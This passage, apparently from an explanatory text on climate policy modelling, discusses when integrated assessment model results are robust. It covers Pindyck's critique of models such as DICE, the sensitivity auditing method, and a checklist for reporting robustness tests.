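A policy can also be robust when no forecast is. Carrying an umbrella prepares someone for rain or sunshine but doesn't tell them which to expect. Likewise, a climate policy chosen by robust decision making can perform well across many futures without showing which is likely. It is too strong to say that such a policy works "whatever is true", because the test covers only the futures that the analyst thought of.

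### When a change breaks the result

If a result changes when one assumption is changed, it depends on that assumption, but a result that holds across many versions of a model may still depend on some assumption. A change in the result matters only if the new version is plausible. For example, most energy forecasts would fail in a model that assumes free energy from 2030, but that failure would be uninformative.

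Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that when a result fails to hold under a different assumption, it may be an artefact of a convenient equation, or the modeller may have found a real cause that deserves study. In RESPONSE, for example, switching from a quadratic to an S-shaped damage function eliminated the median emissions cut in 2050. Because real damage may have thresholds, the modeller can't dismiss the S-curve as a mathematical convenience, and the failure raises a question for climate research. It does not show that the quadratic is wrong or that the cut should be zero.

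Some results are useful because economists know when they fail. Under the first theorem of welfare economics, a market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off, provided that conditions such as the absence of pollution and of public goods like lighthouses are met. Kuorikoski and colleagues note that economists use the theorem to explain why real markets are *inefficient*. Similarly, when a forecast holds only with perfect foresight, planners learn that it matters how far ahead investors look.

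### Disagreement about choices

Models can also give different results because people have not yet agreed on which values to apply. The social cost of carbon in DICE is about 15 times as high at a discount rate of 1% as at 5%, and people disagree about the rate partly because they hold different values. The average of the two figures may match nobody's values, so an analyst should report the results separately for each set of values.

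Models can also disagree because they assume different future decisions. Whether such a disagreement reflects ignorance depends partly on who is using the forecast. Suppose one model projects 20% nuclear power in 2050 because it assumes that governments will support new plants, and another projects none because it assumes a ban. A government can choose between these outcomes, but an investor with no influence over the government is uncertain which will happen and can reasonably assign probabilities to them.

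Many disagreements, including the one about the discount rate, combine ignorance and choice. It helps to ask what would make two modellers agree. If the answer is better data, the gap between their results measures ignorance. If the modellers would still disagree with perfect data about the present, the gap probably reflects values or decisions that people have yet to make. (Chance events can also keep them apart.)

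### Pindyck's case against the models

The economist Robert Pindyck has made the best-known case that IAMs lend false precision to climate policy. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Pindyck answered the question in the title with "very little". The argument concerns cost-benefit models such as DICE and has three main parts:

- Modellers can choose inputs such as the discount rate almost freely, and these choices have huge effects on the SCC.
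- Damage functions have no foundation in theory or data, especially at high temperatures.
- The models say nothing useful about catastrophic outcomes, which may be the main reason to cut emissions.

In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), Pindyck argued that the models can mislead policymakers into thinking the forecasts are scientifically legitimate. He proposed asking experts how likely very large losses are and how much the world would have to cut emissions to prevent them. A short calculation from their answers then gives an average benefit per tonne of emissions cut.

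Two replies appeared in the same journal in 2017. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock argued that the US government needs an estimate of the SCC to assess regulations, and that the remedy for weak models is to keep improving them. John Weyant, who helped lead the EMF27 comparison, defended IAMs mainly as a source of insight into how the parts of the problem fit together. Modellers can also point out that later versions of DICE and its relatives include tipping points.

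Pindyck is right that the models cannot estimate the social cost of carbon (SCC) precisely. Damage curves that nearly agree at 1 °C of warming can differ widely at 6 °C, and adding a tipping point to a model still leaves its probability unknown. But his argument is weaker against comparisons within a model. Lang's finding that regional welfare weights alone lower peak warming in RICE by about 0.1 °C does not depend on RICE predicting peak warming well.

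Experts can also share errors, because they read the same papers and may use the same models, so the correlation formula applies to their opinions too. It is also harder to find out what drives an expert's answer. The critics of the Kotz study could remove Uzbekistan from the data and see the result change, but no one can test how a single paper influenced an expert in the same way. Expert judgement is most useful for stating probabilities that the models lack, and modellers can then test how much those probabilities matter.

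### Who framed the question

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed *sensitivity auditing* in 2013 to examine the whole process behind a model's result, including the choice of question and model, which an ordinary sensitivity analysis takes as given. Auditors also ask who commissioned the work, who stands to gain from it, which questions the modellers left out, and whether a complicated model was used mainly to impress the reader.

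The method has seven rules. One is to look for the modellers' unstated assumptions, and another is to find the sensitive assumptions before critics do. The auditor also checks whether anyone has understated the uncertainty to make a policy look well founded, or exaggerated it to delay regulation. The rule that goes furthest beyond ordinary testing is to check whether the calculations suit the question, as well as whether they are correct.

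In EMF27, for example, modeling teams asked how much a climate target would cost without CCS or nuclear power, and they varied energy supply much more than demand. A company that sells CCS would find that question useful, while someone interested in public transport or smaller homes might first ask how much energy people will need. Both could run the same model correctly and draw attention to different policies.

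An audit lists concerns without measuring how much each one affects the result, and auditors have interests and preferred questions too. A hostile auditor could use the rules to dismiss any unwelcome model, since every model leaves something out. Auditors should therefore try to test each concern by rerunning the model, for example with the growth of energy demand halved, and report whether the conclusion changes.

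### What to report

Gelman (2017) published a letter from Diomides Mavroyiannis, a doctoral student in economics, who had never heard a speaker say that a result had failed a robustness check. If researchers report only the checks that a result passes, readers cannot tell whether the result is robust or the failed checks were left out. Choosing which changes to test before running the model would help, as would publishing every run.

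The checklist below uses the 2030 emissions cuts from the DICE working paper as an example.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact result, and which kind of robustness it has | The optimal cut in 2030 is 24%. It does not depend on the changes listed below, which is not evidence that it will happen. |
| What changed between runs | The level of damage, the discount rate (1–4%) and a 2 °C limit |
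| What stayed the same in every run | One planner, perfect foresight and the limit on how fast cuts can grow |
| How the versions were made comparable | The high-damage run raises total damage, so it does not test the shape of the curve. |
| Constraints that bind in every run | The limit of 12 percentage points per five-year step |
| Changes that broke the result | A discount rate of 5% lowers the cut to 19%. |
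| Runs that found no solution | Their number and the settings that caused them, or a statement that there were none |
| Evidence for the shared assumptions | Data on how fast countries have cut emissions in the past |
| Who chose the question and the alternatives | The model's developers, who asked what an ideal global policy would be |
| The next test that could break the result | A looser limit on the speed of cuts |
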